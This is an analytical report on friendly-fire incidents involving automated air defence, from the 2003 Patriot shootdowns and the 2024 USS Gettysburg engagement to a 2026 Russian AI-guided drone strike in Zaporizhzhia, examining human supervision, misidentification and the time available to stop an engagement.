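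Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from the area around Karbala. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. A battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for its own position. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

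Hawley describes the last step differently. In his account, the officer at the command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the officer either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. If this is right, nobody decided to fire at that moment, although people were operating every station.

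The crew had only seconds before the predicted impact. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, reconstructed the event from Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (2004). He reports that the battery's operators could have opened the data showing the target's speed, but the missiles launched before anyone did. About 100 miles to the south, the system then showed the other F/A-18 as a missile too. The crew there had orders to launch but had more time, so its officers held fire to study the data, and the second jet survived.

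The Washington Post and Hawley do not mention any IFF fault on White's aircraft. Hawley writes that radar interference created a false missile track and that the battery fired at it. When the interceptor turned on its own seeker, it found the F/A-18 instead of a missile. If he is right, a working IFF might not have helped, because a reply from the aircraft would not necessarily have cleared a separate track that had no aircraft behind it. Central Command's summary instead treats the jet as the object on the screens. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which makes the dispute hard to resolve.

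The battery that shot down the Tornado lacked a wider picture of the airspace. On 2 April, the communications worked, but the exchange of reports spread a mistake and made it more convincing. As with the crew and ground force at Kunduz, people treated agreement as confirmation although nobody had identified the target independently.

### What the 18% figure shows

American Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi missiles, and two destroyed friendly aircraft:

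2 ÷ 11 = 18%

The Army had reason to treat this as unacceptable, but there were too few engagements to establish a general rate. If the engagements had been independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 2% to 52%. They were not fully independent, because many shared the same software, training and airspace rules.

The percentage also depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fired. If Patriot had engaged 198 Iraqi missiles and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the share would have been 1%, although the same number of aircrew would have died. The 18% excludes the F-16 incident because Patriot did not fire, and it also excludes the near miss with the second F/A-18.

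Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Even a low error rate could make many missile warnings false, because friendly sorties outnumbered the nine missiles Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and misread only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, and almost a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. Riggs reports that there were in fact hundreds of false missile tracks.

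The two cases show that known weaknesses could combine to kill people even when crews followed their training, but not how often this would happen in another war.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the shootdowns. He described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team there spent months reading the investigations, interviewing staff and watching crews train.

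Its explanation began with what Hawley calls undisciplined automation, in which designers automate whatever they can without considering the effect on operators, who are left with the tasks the machine can't handle. Patriot's designers and testers paid little attention to what these tasks were, whether people could do them, and how to train for them. Tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army assumed that operators would compensate but never tested this assumption.

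Training made the problem worse. Crews practised fixed drills and passed if they carried them out correctly, so they were poorly prepared for a convincing but false symbol. Army culture taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training. Hawley therefore attributes the crews' automation bias, which controlled experiments have also found in other settings, largely to the organisation.

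Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a catch-22 in which the Army automates a task because a computer can supposedly do it better than a person, then expects a person to notice when the computer is wrong. They say that people have "positive human control" only if they decide whether to fire by thinking about the target, rather than following the system's recommendation without question.

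Hawley's best-known claim is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. A veto button gives an operator control only if the operator can recognise when to use it. By this standard, a crew in semi-automatic mode that approves every engagement the system proposes has no influence on the choice of targets.

The events of 2003 support the claim but also show its limits. On 2 April, officers to the south, who had the same system but more time, stopped a launch. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw 15 supposed missiles at once and lost contact with its command post. It had authority to fire, but according to Riggs, its commanders no longer trusted the display and held back. Neither crew had completed new training in the meantime. More time and a reason for doubt were apparently enough to make them effective supervisors, at least on those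 occasions.

Hawley's diagnosis has unusual support because he made much of it before the shootdowns. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on the risks of automated air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that happened. But the paper predicted kinds of error, not how often they would occur, so it can't show how far better training would have reduced the risk.

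### Critics of the software and its management

Other critics put more of the blame on the equipment. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, told MIT Technology Review that nearby batteries may have picked up each other's radar signals and turned them into false targets. He also thought something was wrong with the interceptors' homing, because they had made large course corrections to reach the jets. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, blamed the software and doubted that Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, understood it well enough.

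Critics also faulted the managers who kept using the system. Joseph Cirincione, who had led the congressional study of the 1991 war, said the Army should have stood Patriot down after the first shootdown. Before the 2003 war, the Army had tested the newest interceptor only four times under partly realistic conditions. Of the seven interceptors in those tests, two destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow and four missed or failed to launch.

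A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army document that Riggs cites, nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about them. At a command post in Kuwait, Riggs's team saw a Raytheon employee rush in, shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Raytheon's on-site trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

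Raytheon replied that the main shortfalls, in identification and awareness of the surrounding airspace, went beyond Patriot. The Army announced in December 2004 that Patriot had succeeded in protecting troops from ballistic missiles (*10 December 2004 Military News* (2004)). Both statements are compatible with serious faults in the system, because it can stop every missile that threatens a defended area and still be dangerous to aircraft.

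Hawley agrees that the software misclassified targets, so the disagreement is mostly about what to fix first. Narrower classification criteria might have saved the Tornado even with the same crew, and a clear warning that making the launchers ready would fire them might have saved White. These are strong arguments for fixing the software and displays, but such fixes mainly prevent errors that somebody has already found. Better-trained operators might catch new ones if they have enough time.

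### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units during operations, made the quickest and most drastic change. After the second shootdown, it took away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot units launched no more missiles during the invasion. The rule protected aircraft, but getting permission to fire can take longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

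The head of the British air command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures would help in a case like the Tornado's, but less with a false track.

The Army later replaced the improvised use of standby with a setting called Weapon Safe. Operators using it must explicitly consent to each engagement, as Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). This prevents an order to "get ready" from firing the weapon. However, crews may again lack time to consent to each engagement in a large missile attack, and they can still consent without checking.

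The Army also tried moving engagement decisions from the two operators in the control station to a larger team at the battalion, the Fire Coordination Center, which would have more information about the airspace. It tested this arrangement in 2006 along with new software meant to correct many of the problems from 2003. Hawley wrote in 2007 that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Crews had completed their training events without reaching the required performance, so the test could not show how well the new arrangement would work with a competent crew. These problems were mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

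Training changed less than the equipment. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School ran a demonstration in which experienced operators coached crews through difficult cases with repeated practice and feedback. The results were positive, and units could then acquire extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. Soldiers also kept moving to other jobs before they became expert. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

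By 2017, Hawley saw some progress. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, and trainees learned to question its classifications and practised cases like those of 2003. But training was not much longer, and similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley had come to doubt that people could reliably supervise such a system at all, though he still supported automation against large missile attacks that would overwhelm a crew.

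Later friendly-fire incidents don't provide a clear test of these changes. In 2024, a warship, the USS Gettysburg, shot down a Navy jet. When three American F-15s were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026, suspicion initially fell on a Kuwaiti Patriot battery, but New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) notes that sources told The Wall Street Journal a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire brought down an F-16 that crashed into the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 (Political Wire, *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing*, 2026), but it has not publicly linked the loss to Patriot.

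## Misidentified aircraft and the time left to stop an engagement

Unlike a Patriot battery in automatic mode, a warship usually fires a long-range missile only if its captain decides to, so the captain is in the loop. But the captain decides from the combat information centre, a room of consoles inside the ship, and can't see the target. The decision depends on a picture that machines assemble from radar, radio replies and reports from other ships and aircraft. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet because this picture was wrong and the crew did not question it in time.

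### How a track receives an identity

The ship's radar follows each object it detects as a track with a position, height, speed and course. These give clues to what the object is but don't show whose it is. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three American cruisers, describes the other evidence in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. His ships had Aegis, the U.S. Navy's automated air-defence system, which combines the evidence and shows each track as a symbol on the operators' screens.

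| Input | What it adds | What can happen if it is missing or old |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar | Position, height, speed and course | The track disappears, then returns as a new one without its old identity |
| Identification friend or foe (IFF) | A coded reply from a friendly aircraft | A friendly aircraft looks like one that can't reply |
| Link 16, a military data link | The aircraft's own report of who and where it is | The software can't match the report to a track, or picks the wrong one |
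| Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network for sharing tracks | What other ships and aircraft detect | The ship has to rely on its own sensors |
| Electronic warfare receivers | The type of radar the aircraft is using | Nobody recognises the aircraft by its signals |

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is the last check before a launch. The ship sends an encrypted query, in a format called Mode 5, that only friendly aircraft can answer. According to Eyer, Aegis sends this query automatically before any missile shot and prevents the crew from firing at a track that has given a valid reply. But if the reply gets stuck in the software, the operators don't see it and the automatic block may not work either.

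The software also has to match each report to the correct track. Suppose two jets are flying in line at 300 knots, five nautical miles apart. At that speed, a jet covers five nautical miles a minute, so the second jet is now at the position the first reported a minute ago. If the software treats that report as current, it may label the second jet as the first and leave the first without a label. Software can reduce this error by estimating how far a jet has moved since its report, but the estimate is less accurate if the jet has since turned or slowed down.

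A missing IFF reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, as the loss of the British Tornado showed, so the crew's orders determine how to treat the aircraft. Eyer writes that when a group of ships is under attack, the defending ships must destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under that rule, a fault in a ship's own equipment can lead its crew to target a friendly aircraft.

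### Correct data on USS Vincennes

A crew with good data can still make this kind of mistake by misreading them. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

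The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed, but operators reported that it was descending towards the ship. One operator had also picked up a military IFF reply, probably from another aircraft at the airport. Someone had labelled the track an F-14 early on, and the investigators concluded that the crew, under stress, interpreted later readings to fit that label.

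The displays also made the error easier to make. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it on a small display and compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Thirty-six years later, the crew of Gettysburg also had wrong expectations, but this time some of the data were missing.

### The night of 21–22 December 2024

Gettysburg was responsible for air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group had entered the Red Sea a week earlier to fight the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that was firing missiles and drones at ships. On 21 December the group launched its first strike on Yemen, and the Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected.

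The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation of the shootdown in December 2025, with reports on three other mishaps (U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025)). The times below are in Universal Time, three hours behind local time. They come from Marine Corps Times and from Dhruv Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer who analysed the report in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026).

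| Time, 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, which stays down until just after 21:00 |
| 18:17 | The strike aircraft take off |
| 21:51 | All the strike aircraft are back on the carrier, but some tankers and patrol jets are still flying |
| 23:23 | Gettysburg detects two approaching tracks |
| 23:24–23:26 | Gettysburg fires a missile at each of them |
| 23:25 | The strike group's lawyer notices friendly symbols on a supposed enemy missile |
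| Almost 23:30 | The admiral's watch officer has still not ordered the ship to stop |

The tracks were two F/A-18F Super Hornets on their way to land. The first had been refuelling other jets and was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots. Its crew saw the launch and assumed the ship was firing at a drone or a cruise missile. Then the missile turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived.

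The second jet was about five miles behind the first. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the trailing jet's crew saw the explosion, then a second missile launch. The pilot switched on the afterburners and had a hand on the ejection handle when the missile's motor burned out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea.

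Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly jet. This time somebody on board yelled "abort" before the ship fired, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025).

### Why the crew expected a missile

Part of the explanation is how little the crew had been able to prepare before the tracks appeared. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a planned ten-day training voyage to two days. One official on the strike group's staff complained that two days had left no time to try something, see it fail and try another way.

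Gettysburg's crew did not help plan the strike. Shukla writes that they had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing and did not have the plan for the patrol fighters or the distances at which fighters would hand targets over to ships. After the Houthis responded, commanders reassigned some strike jets to defend the group. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called superiors to raise concerns. By the time the two Super Hornets approached, people on Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, which would naturally lead them to take an unidentified track for an enemy.

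Several of the inputs that could have corrected this belief were unreliable. The watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 IFF faults a day in the week before the shootdown. Five failures and resets occurred in the last five hours, about twice the average rate. The ship did not report them to the strike group, although its standing orders required every ship to have working IFF. The faults TWZ lists include old replies on the screen, missing Mode 5 replies, and replies that did not match the shared tracks.

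The radar picture was also incomplete. Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land safely, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The group's radar aircraft, an E-2D Hawkeye, had a radar fault. A new shift was taking over in the combat information centre at about this time, and the people on duty did not know that the IFF was failing. They saw the two jets labelled "unknown" and attributed the missing friendly replies to the aircraft rather than to their own faulty equipment.

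Eyer adds details from unnamed people with knowledge of the event. One operator had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the first jet before the helicopter landing, but when the radar found the jet again, the crew labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the software. Eyer published this account months before the investigation came out. The Navy's later findings about IFF and Link 16 support the general picture, but not necessarily these particular events.

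The track's speed and height might still have raised doubts. Many anti-ship missiles fly close to the water at more than 500 knots, but this track was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots. It is unclear whether anyone on Gettysburg compared these values with the label. On 2 April 2003, officers at a Patriot battery saved a jet by stopping to look at this kind of data.

### The findings on the captain and the crew

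The investigators put most of the blame on the captain, Justin Hodges, and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*). They found that he had lost track of the situation and that the team could not help him regain his understanding of it. They also faulted people at several levels for missing warning signs, keeping quiet about concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. Some had been on watch for more than nine hours.

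The Navy calls one of these failures a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people with contrary information did not press it until somebody listened. According to Eyer, a woman announced on the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough to be heard over everything else. TWZ reports that people on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators also found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped Gettysburg from firing at the second jet. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged that he had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and a strike group that was not proficient enough.

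Before the report came out, Eyer warned that the Navy tends to blame one captain without addressing wider problems. Eyer also wrote that the Navy had installed rushed software on Gettysburg without telling the crew about its serious faults, which is a good reason not to hold the captain responsible for the software itself. But the ship's log recorded the IFF failures, so people on board knew enough to distrust a missing reply. The investigators concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced the risk from both the equipment and the poorly prepared watch. Their criticism of the captain seems fair if it includes the failure to find out about these problems in the hours before the decision.

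Shukla puts more weight on how the strike group divided the work. An officer on Truman controlled the fighters, while Gettysburg controlled the air-defence missiles. The group used "command by negation", in which subordinates act on the commander's general intent unless a superior overrules them. This puts the superior on the loop. Shukla argues that the method suits a force whose systems all work, and that the group should have tightened control once it knew IFF and the data link were unreliable.

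The argument for a different rule when equipment fails is convincing. But the strike group's staff did not know about the IFF failures, so they had no reason to change the rule. Requiring the carrier's approval for every shot would also have slowed the defense against real missiles. The Air Force's decision to take away Patriot units' authority to fire in 2003 had the same drawback.

### The time available to stop an engagement

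Once a missile is in the air, a supervisor can save the aircraft only if the whole response fits within the missile's flight:

time left to stop = flight time − (time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to act)

The supervisor must first realise that the target may be friendly, which can take much longer than seeing that the ship has fired. The supervisor must then decide whether the doubt is strong enough to stop the shot, find a free radio circuit, and make the order understood. The ship's crew still has to carry it out.

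The supervisor must also give the right order. In American air defence, "hold fire" is an emergency order that also applies to missiles in flight, if the crew can still prevent them from hitting. "Cease fire" prevents further launches but lets missiles already in flight continue, so it may save other aircraft but not the one already fired on. The Standard Missile-2 (SM-2), which Gettysburg fired, homes on radar energy that the ship reflects off the target, so the crew has some control over it after launch.

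The Vincennes case gives a rough idea of the flight time. Its missiles, from the same family, hit the airliner about eight nautical miles (15 kilometres) from the ship, a flight of about 19 seconds at an average of 800 metres a second. In the Gettysburg case, the crew of the second jet saw the first missile explode before the ship launched the second, so the first missile's flight was shorter than the interval between launches. Shukla puts that interval at about 40 seconds and WHRO at 92.

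The next table compares these times with two hypothetical responses. The quick one takes 30 seconds: 10 to notice, 10 to decide, 5 to transmit and 5 to act. The slow one takes twice as long at every step.

| Flight time | Left after a 30-second response | Left after a 60-second response |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Too late by 10 seconds | Too late by 40 seconds |
| 40 seconds | 10 seconds | Too late by 20 seconds |
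| 90 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |

If the first missile flew for about 20 seconds, nobody on the carrier could realistically have stopped it after launch. Gettysburg announced by radio that it was engaging a target, but it did so in the same minute as the launch and identified the target by a track number. A supervisor on the carrier would have had to find that number on a screen and compare it with the positions of the returning jets. Command by negation therefore gave the carrier almost no chance to prevent the first shot.

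There was more time to stop the second shot. If the carrier's staff realised the mistake when the first missile hit, 20 seconds after its launch, they had another 20 seconds before the second launch by Shukla's figure, or 72 by WHRO's. Even a slow response of 60 seconds would have come in time by WHRO's figure. By Shukla's, a quick response would have come ten seconds after the second launch, when the crew could save the jet only by diverting or destroying the missile.

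The difference affects how fair it is to criticise the admiral. The finding is easy to defend if the interval was 92 seconds. If it was 40 seconds, the staff would have had to understand the situation almost immediately after learning that one of their ships was shooting at their own jets. The two intervals may start from different events, and the redacted report leaves some doubt.

Neither figure is an excuse for the delay that followed. The admiral's watch officer gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. That is more than three times the longer interval between the launches and about seven times the shorter one. During that time a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and word spread among the staff that this might be friendly fire. Both missiles had hit or missed well before the five minutes were up.

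The shout that saved the third jet was quicker because it came from someone on Gettysburg, so nobody had to relay it from another ship, and because it came before launch, so the crew only had to hold fire. The investigators concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. This is most plausible for the period before the first launch, since Gettysburg detected the tracks about a minute before firing and its crew had known about the IFF failures for hours.

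The captain had limited time to check the tracks. Suppose radar finds a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 280 metres a second, and the ship has to destroy it at least five kilometres out. The missile covers those 25 kilometres in 89 seconds. If the ship's own missile needs ten seconds to reach it, the captain must fire within 79 seconds, or earlier to leave time for a second shot. A track flying at 300 knots would take 162 seconds to cover the same distance, leaving 152 seconds to decide. A captain who noticed the lower speed would have had a reason to doubt the label and almost twice as long to check it.

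The targeted crews could do very little to shorten the response. Both crews had switched off their jets' electronic warfare equipment to land, and the first crew understood what was happening only when the missile changed course. Nobody had warned the pilots of Gettysburg's own helicopter either. They were approaching the deck wearing night-vision goggles when the first launch dazzled them, and they were still close by when the second missile left the ship.

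### What the Navy corrected

The Navy spent more than $55 million after the shootdown to correct faults in Aegis. According to TWZ, officials said that the problem with how IFF worked with other systems existed "across the board", not only on Gettysburg. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, so other crews may have faced the same risk without knowing it. Officials said the software work was still under way in December 2025.

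The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, and the investigators recommended sending their report to dozens of units. Shukla writes that in the short term the strike group flew much less and adopted stricter rules for air defence. These rules probably made another such mistake less likely but also reduced what the group could do in the middle of a campaign.

Hodges left command in January 2025. Marine Corps Times reports that the Navy relieved the captain. "Relieved" can also describe an ordinary change of command, and Eyer writes that Hodges was not dismissed. Officials said they had held everyone involved accountable but declined to publish names or penalties.

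The software corrections should reduce the number of friendly aircraft that appear as unknown. They wouldn't have alerted the new watch to the failing equipment or led anyone on the carrier to give the order to stop. Solving those problems depends on the training, which the Navy can test by hiding an IFF fault in an exercise and timing how long the crew takes to notice it and how long an order from the carrier takes to reach the ship.

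### The F-15Es over Kuwait and the F-16 near Hormuz

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* separates official statements from what unnamed sources told reporters. U.S. Central Command called the losses "an apparent friendly fire incident", and American officials initially attributed them to Kuwaiti air defences without specifying whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft.

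Sources told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Air & Space Forces Magazine also reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Officials had not confirmed either report when Ryan wrote.

By September, the Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for American lawmakers, listed all three jets as destroyed by friendly fire (Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). The general cause is therefore fairly well established, but neither government appears to have published findings on how the shooter identified the jets or whether their IFF was working. It isn't yet clear whether the main failure was in the equipment, the coordination or the pilot's judgment.

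If one fighter did fire three missiles, the times were probably even shorter than on Gettysburg. A missile averaging 800 metres a second covers ten kilometres in under 13 seconds. A controller on the ground could hardly have stopped the first shot, but might have stopped the second or third, depending on the time between them.

An American F-16 that crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 may also have been shot down by another fighter. One of the main theories was that a second F-16 was aiming at an Iranian cruise missile and locked on to the first jet by mistake. The first jet may have been chasing the same missile, an official told The New York Times, according to La Jornada's *EE.UU. investiga si derribó su propio caza F-16 cerca de Irán*. In that case, the second pilot could have identified the missile correctly and still hit the friendly aircraft beside it.

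The evidence is still contradictory. On the day of the crash, The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was treating it as a likely Iranian missile strike, according to World Israel News' *‘WSJ’: US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reports that American intelligence had seen no launch flashes on the ground, and that intercepted messages showed Iranian officials asking who had shot the jet down. But officials had not ruled out hostile fire or a mechanical failure. One told CNN that near misses between friendly forces had been common in the strait because pilots have to fly close to drones and missiles to shoot them down.

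## Weapons that select a target without a final human decision

A shout of "abort" saved the third jet near USS Gettysburg because the people who heard it could still hold fire. A drone that has lost its radio link can't receive that order. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, links often fail close to the target, so both sides now use software on the drone to carry out more of the attack. A person still chooses the target for most of these weapons, but software chooses it for a few, apparently including a Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026.

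### Why the link fails near the target

The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by watching video from its camera. Jammers cut the radio link between pilot and drone by overwhelming the signal with noise. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank, describes large jammers that cover wide areas and portable ones that protect a single valuable target within about 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian units sometimes jam their own drones. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* puts the number of jammers along the front in the tens of thousands.

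A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 250 metres to its target in ten seconds. A truck driving at ten metres a second moves 100 metres in that time, so if jamming cuts the drone's link to its pilot 250 metres from the truck and the drone flies straight on, it will miss.

Shekhovtsov, in *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, identifies jamming as the main force behind drone development on both sides. Drones can withstand jamming without removing the pilot. Some trail a fibre-optic cable that carries video and commands and that jammers can't block, so the pilot can break off the attack until the moment of impact. The long cable adds weight and leaves less room for explosives, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Using on-board software instead avoids the added weight and lost space.

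### Abort, continue or choose

Somebody has to decide before take-off what the drone will do if its link fails.

A drone that loses its pilot's signal to jamming can abort by turning back, landing or crashing. The software then attacks nothing, but anyone with a jammer can stop the mission. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, has a cruise control that can delay an abort. Without selecting a target, it holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming and the pilot can resume the search.

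The drone can also continue to a target that the pilot has already chosen. In a system made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot finds a truck on the video and flips a switch. A red square encloses the truck and the software takes over the flying. The pilot is in the loop when choosing the truck, but can't call off the attack if the link then fails. An artillery crew can't call back a shell either, but the drone can follow the truck if it drives away.

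Another Ukrainian system, ZIR, can lock on to a target from a kilometre away, which is 40 seconds of flight at 25 metres a second. A person can walk more than 50 metres in that time, so a truck that stood alone when the pilot chose it may have people beside it when the drone arrives.

Finally, operators can give the drone an area and some types of object to look for, and let its software choose the target. This is the only case in which the machine decides what to hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once somebody has activated it (Outlook India, 2026). A warship's close-in gun in automatic mode also fits this definition, but the ship's crew is on board and can switch it off.

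Designers who start by making a drone cope with a lost link may end up removing the link, as happened with Russia's V2U. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile network modems, so they probably depended partly on an operator. Those it recovered in October and November had no means of communication. Such a drone has no link to jam. It also escapes detectors that listen for control signals, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) points out. But the operator has no contact with it on any flight, even when no one would have jammed the link.

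### How image recognition locks on, selects and fails

The software can lock onto an object without identifying it, using only a patch of the picture. In each new video frame, it finds the area that best matches the patch, measures how far this area is from the centre of the view, and steers to reduce the distance. The homing system on Russia's mass-produced Molniya drone follows a moving object that contrasts with its background, without classifying it as a tank or a car. Such software may switch to the wrong object if the target passes behind a tree or close to a similar vehicle.

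To select a target, a weapon needs a detector, usually a neural network trained on thousands of labelled pictures. The detector draws boxes around objects in the video and gives each box a type and a score. The V2U drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, a freely available detector. A further rule then uses the scores to trigger an attack, for example by sending the drone at the highest-scoring military truck above some threshold. The score reflects how closely an object resembles the training pictures, but doesn't show who owns the object or who is standing next to it.

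As with Patriot's missile warnings in 2003, even a fairly accurate detector can raise many false alarms where harmless objects far outnumber real targets. Suppose an area contains one military truck and 50 civilian ones, and the detector labels 90% of military trucks and 5% of civilian trucks as military. On average it will mark 0.9 military trucks and 2.5 civilian ones:

2.5 ÷ (0.9 + 2.5) = 74%

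Almost three-quarters of the trucks the detector marks are therefore civilian. On a stretch of front with 50 military trucks and one civilian truck, almost every truck it marked would be military.

Both armies also use decoys, such as inflatable tanks and false artillery positions. Developers can retrain a detector once they have pictures of a new decoy, but retraining helps less when soldiers and farmers drive the same model of pickup. Fog, snow, darkness and dense streets cause further errors, especially if few of the training pictures showed them. Defenders in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia exploit this weakness by propping plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports. The sheeting may hide a propane tank from the software, but the drone could then select something else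 nearby.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that looks like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) investigated the strike for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Ukrainian officers and drone experts believe its software was meant to choose the exact target on arrival, most likely propane tanks.

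The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Early reports gave two dead and nine injured. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) reports that Bubynets died in hospital, which may explain the difference.

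Kramer's sources gave reasons for thinking that no person picked the final target. The Molniyas they examined had cameras but no antennas, and the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Radio steering is therefore very unlikely, but as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes, a drone without an antenna might be following a programmed route.

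The computers, Nvidia Jetson Orin modules sold commercially for a few hundred dollars, are better evidence. Ukrainian officials said the module from the attack was not encrypted, so they could read its contents. They found terrain images for navigation and code showing which types of object the drone had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. A drone that only flies to stored coordinates would not need that code.

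Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, whose country is at war with Russia, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Reporters saw two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia recognised its modules in their photographs. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. The drones may also have differed from one another, since Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes another recovered Molniya with a different computer board, the FlyCore FC-202.

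The evidence is strong that Russia was attacking the city with Molniya drones that had image-recognition computers and no radio link, and fairly strong that their software could select targets. The evidence is weaker on whether the fatal drone had selected a target before it hit the wall and, if so, which one. Ukraine could strengthen the case by letting outside engineers examine the code and any surviving flight record.

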